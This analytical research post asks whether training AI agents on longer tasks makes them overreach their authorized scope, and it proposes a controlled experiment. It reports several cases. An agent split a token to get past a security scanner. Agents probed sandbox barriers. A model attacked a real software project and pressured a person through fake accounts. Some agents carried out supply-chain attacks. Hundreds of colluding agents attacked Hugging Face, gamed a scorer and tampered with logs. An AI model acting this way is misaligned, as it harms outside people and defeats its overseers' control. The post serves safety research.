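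Instrumental value is less clearly related to the horizon. Long tasks contain more obstacles that an unauthorized shortcut would help the agent overcome, but each shortcut may be worth less. Suppose an agent passes each remaining stage of a task with probability 0.9, and a locked account will end the run unless the agent uses someone else's password. With one stage left, using the password raises the chance of success by 90 percentage points. With ten stages left, the gain is about 35 points. Training on long tasks would thus reinforce such shortcuts more often, but less strongly each time.

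### Forgotten instructions

The most direct evidence about run length comes from OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It then trained the model to remember them and reports that it "remained aligned through longer rollouts".

Forgetting would make the per-opportunity rate rise with run length even if the training horizon never changed. Suppose an agent overreaches on 0.05% of its actions while it remembers a restriction and on 1% once it has forgotten it, and that it forgets with probability 0.1% at each action. Over a run of 50 actions, it overreaches on an average of 0.07% of them. Over a run of 2,000, the average is 0.59%, eight times as high. This difference comes from run length alone, so comparisons between agents have to use the same point in a run.

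OpenAI's evidence is stronger than an incident count because the company trained a model to recall its instructions and saw a result. It is hard to tell how much of that result came from better memory, because OpenAI also built new evaluations from the observed failures and added a monitor in the same period, and it published no rates from before or after. The training may also have taught the model to give its instructions more weight.

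Forgetting also doesn't explain some of the overreach that OpenAI describes. In one case, an agent tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, it split the token in two and reassembled it at runtime. It stated, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The agent that published its results on GitHub may have forgotten that it was supposed to use only Slack, but it knew about the barrier around it, because it spent an hour looking for a weakness there.

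AISI tested something close to forgetting in a follow-up to its July incident, in which agents running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a person into approving it. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave the model a summary of its work so far and let it continue. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but Mythos 5 attacked about as often as before. When AISI asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model answered that it would, then went ahead. Its reasoning often concluded, wrongly, that the target was simulated, and never made the opposite mistake.

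The edits restored a fact about the target but not the rule about scope, so they do not fully rule out forgetting. But better memory would not fix a model that attacks right after reading that its target is a real person.

### Two rankings of the same models

AISI published the best-known overreach rates in September 2026, from simulations with three OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. The targets were outside the scope of the exercise, and nobody had requested the attacks. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks when AISI rewrote the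 instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model began from a summary of earlier failed attempts. If all three models started this way, their rates are easier to compare than ordinary incident counts, because every run began with a similar incentive to overreach. But the rates are per run, so they also depend on how many actions each model takes. If both models had the same constant rate per action, GPT-6 Astra would reach 29.2% where GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 6.3% by taking 5.3 times as many actions, since $\ln(0.708)/\ln(0.937)\approx5.3$. Much of this difference could arise if the newer model keeps working where its predecessor stops.

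Differences in skill could also explain much of the gap between the two models, because the percentages count completed attacks. If both models had attempted an attack in 35% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 83% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18%, their completion rates would match those AISI found. But AISI also reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out various unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, so it probably attempted more attacks too.

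GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, so in those cases it had not forgotten that there was a limit. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that the model noticed signs of the simulation and may have behaved differently as a result.

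OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. After agents in one of its evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the company built a test of whether a model exceeds its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0.0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent tests, although the system card covers them.

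Both sets of results can be correct. OpenAI's scope test repeats a failure that the company already knew about, and OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in one setting does not establish reliability in others. Each model had the same training history in every test, but the ranking changed with the situation and the kind of overreach. A longer training horizon that made GPT-6 Astra more likely to overreach in general therefore can't explain both rankings.

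OpenAI later had similar trouble with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the planned release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision suggests that the problem was serious, but like AISI's percentages, it provides little evidence about the cause. Models can differ in size, data, safety training and skill as well as in the length of their training tasks, and none of these comparisons holds the other differences fixed. They also involve only one trained copy of each model, so chance variation between training runs could contribute to the results.

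More capable models do not always have longer runs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into a simulated company network, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. If each model overreached at a constant rate of 1% per hour (an invented figure), a run of median length would have a 14% chance of containing an overreach for GPT-6.2 Astra and a 35% chance for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model would seem much safer only because it finishes sooner.

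### Replays from one point

Anthropic's own analysis of the Mythos 5 attack, published in October 2026, comes closer to a per-opportunity rate. Anthropic had several models continue the transcript from a chosen point. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models each did so in between 0% and 13%.

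Replays remove the difference in exposure because every model gets the same opportunity after the same history. They also show that an average over actions can mislead. If one situation has an 83% rate of overreach in a run of 2,000 otherwise harmless actions, the average is 0.04% per action, which is far too low for that situation and too high for the rest of the run. Long runs may be riskier mainly because they reach such situations more often. Mythos 5 turned to the real project only after its first attempts at the assigned task had failed, and an agent limited to 50 actions may use them up before reaching that point.

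Anthropic chose the point because Mythos 5 had attacked there, so 83% is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. The comparison also somewhat favours the other models, since they had to continue a history that Mythos 5 had written and that they might never have produced. OpenAI says the task prompt in AISI's original 122 runs identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were not. In those runs, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. This difference is in the same direction as in the replays, but it is again a difference between finished models.

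### The motive in the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack is the largest incident that has been independently investigated. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

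Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a post under the same title that the agents found a universal cheat for the ExploitGym evaluation within four hours. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scorer accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the reconstructed motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked.

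This fits instrumental value much better than hitchhiking. The agents were looking for information that could raise their score, as Shah's prediction about short-term reward would suggest, rather than repeating a habit that had happened to accompany success. But their motive does not show how much the attack affected the score.

A share of 700 in 1,200 is also a poor estimate of how often an agent overreaches when it has the chance. The agents could read each other's messages, so one agent's plan may have drawn in hundreds of others, and statistically the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200. In addition, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so even a careful count of them can be wrong.

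Cheating for a score is common in less dramatic settings. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Because cheating can raise the score, even many such incidents are not evidence that training reinforces useless actions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that strengthened it. That can't be settled from a list of incidents, because the list only covers behaviour after training has ended.

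### Errors and run length

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied errors in general instead of overreach. They asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it might if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or in a different way on each attempt. They split the average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

A model's error can be divided into bias, which is the error of its average behaviour, and variance, which measures how much its attempts differ from each other. The share that comes from variance is called *error-incoherence*. The measurements used at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when the models had reasoned for longer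 or taken more actions.

Longer runs usually come from harder tasks, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. They divided the attempts at each coding task into those with more actions than the median and those with fewer. The two groups scored about equally well, but the longer attempts were more incoherent.

For a single test that the model passes with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is $p$. Two tests that the model passes half the time give an incoherence of 50%, while one test that it always passes and one that it always fails give the same average score but an incoherence of zero. So on the same coding task, the longer attempts failed less predictably but not noticeably more often.

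The same calculation for overreach gives an incoherence of $1-h$, where $h$ is the rate of overreach per opportunity. An overreach that happens 1% of the time counts as 99% incoherent, whatever caused it. In the Mythos 5 replays, the model attacked 83% of the time, so the attack was its normal behaviour at that point in the run and counts as only 17% incoherent. Incoherence can therefore grow on long runs even if agents overreach consistently in particular situations, and its growth does not imply that they overreach more.

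Error-incoherence also does not measure chance drift, which concerns differences between separately trained copies. Hägele and colleagues sampled the same fixed model repeatedly. A model that makes an unneeded access request in 20% of runs is inconsistent from run to run, even if every retrained copy would do so at the same rate. The experiments also varied the length of runs in use but not the training horizon, so they bear on how $h$ might change with $t$ but not on $H$.

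### An experiment that varies the training horizon

To find out whether $h$ rises with $H$, researchers need to control training itself. This is feasible with a small open model:

1. Build tasks out of stages, so that one version takes about 20 calls and another about 200. Adjust the difficulty until the starting model succeeds in 25% of runs at both lengths.
2. Add a tool that reserves extra processors, and an instruction not to reserve more than the task needs. The processors do nothing, and the call does not count toward any limit on turns or tokens. Confirm with reruns that using the tool leaves the success rate unchanged within a stated margin.
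3. Fine-tune the starting model until it uses the tool at about 20% of opportunities. A much rarer action would barely move in either direction.
4. Offer one opportunity per training run at both lengths, and train several copies at each length with different random seeds.
5. Train as many further copies at each length with shuffled rewards.
6. Stop training, put every copy in the same set of test situations, and count how often it reserves the processors.

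Using one opportunity per task at every length separates the effect of horizon from that of exposure, and it also reduces the number of copies needed. With ten opportunities in the long tasks, the earlier estimate was that detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take 31 copies per horizon. With one opportunity at each length, and the same illustrative learning rate and 10,000 training runs per copy, both groups drift by the same small amount, so about seven copies per horizon would be enough if each faces 1,000 test situations.

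A copy that trains on random rewards does not get better at the task, so its rewards would stay at 25% while those of the other copies climb, and the sizes of its updates would differ. A better control pairs each copy trained on shuffled rewards with an ordinary one. For each group of eight runs, the shuffled copy receives its partner's eight scores, assigned to its own runs at random. Both copies then learn from the same scores, but the shuffled copy's rewards do not depend on its actions.

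Shuffling the rewards removes linkage and instrumental value but leaves chance drift and biases such as clipping. If the overreach rate rises with the horizon under real rewards but not under shuffled ones, linkage is the likely cause, because the reruns have already ruled out instrumental value. A rise under both would suggest that the algorithm is the cause. If the average stays at 20% and the copies only scatter around it, chance drift is enough to explain the differences. The effect of length normalization also disappears when the rewards are random, so it could be mistaken for linkage, and the researchers should use a version of GRPO without it.

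Testing whether the horizon effect is larger under real rewards than under shuffled ones takes about twice as many copies, or 14 in each of the four groups. That is 56 training runs and about 62 million tool calls, nearly all in the long tasks. This is a lot for a university group but little for a company that trains agents on software tasks every day.

Two additions to the experiment would test the remaining explanations. To test for forgetting, the researchers could place the opportunity early in some test runs and late in others, and repeat the instruction just before it in half of the runs. To test for instrumental value, they could make the extra processors useful in some training tasks. They should also compare the copies at equal success rates as well as after equal numbers of runs, because copies trained on long tasks may have learned less.

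A single planted action could still be misleading, because linkage can make an action more or less common. The experiment would have to include several useless actions, chosen before training, that correlate differently with success in the starting model.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Rad and colleagues' experiment with random grading covered several training runs but measured accuracy at only one task length. Anthropic's replays measure overreach at a fixed opportunity, but the models' training differed in many ways. OpenAI changed the training of a long-running agent and saw better behaviour on long runs, but did not report how often the agent overreached per opportunity.

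Companies could get part of the answer from existing training runs, because developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. They could test each copy in the same few hundred situations, with the same unneeded permission available, to see whether and when the rate of overreach per opportunity rose during reinforcement learning. A rise soon after the tasks got longer would be a reason to run the full experiment, though other changes to the training at the same time could also have caused it.
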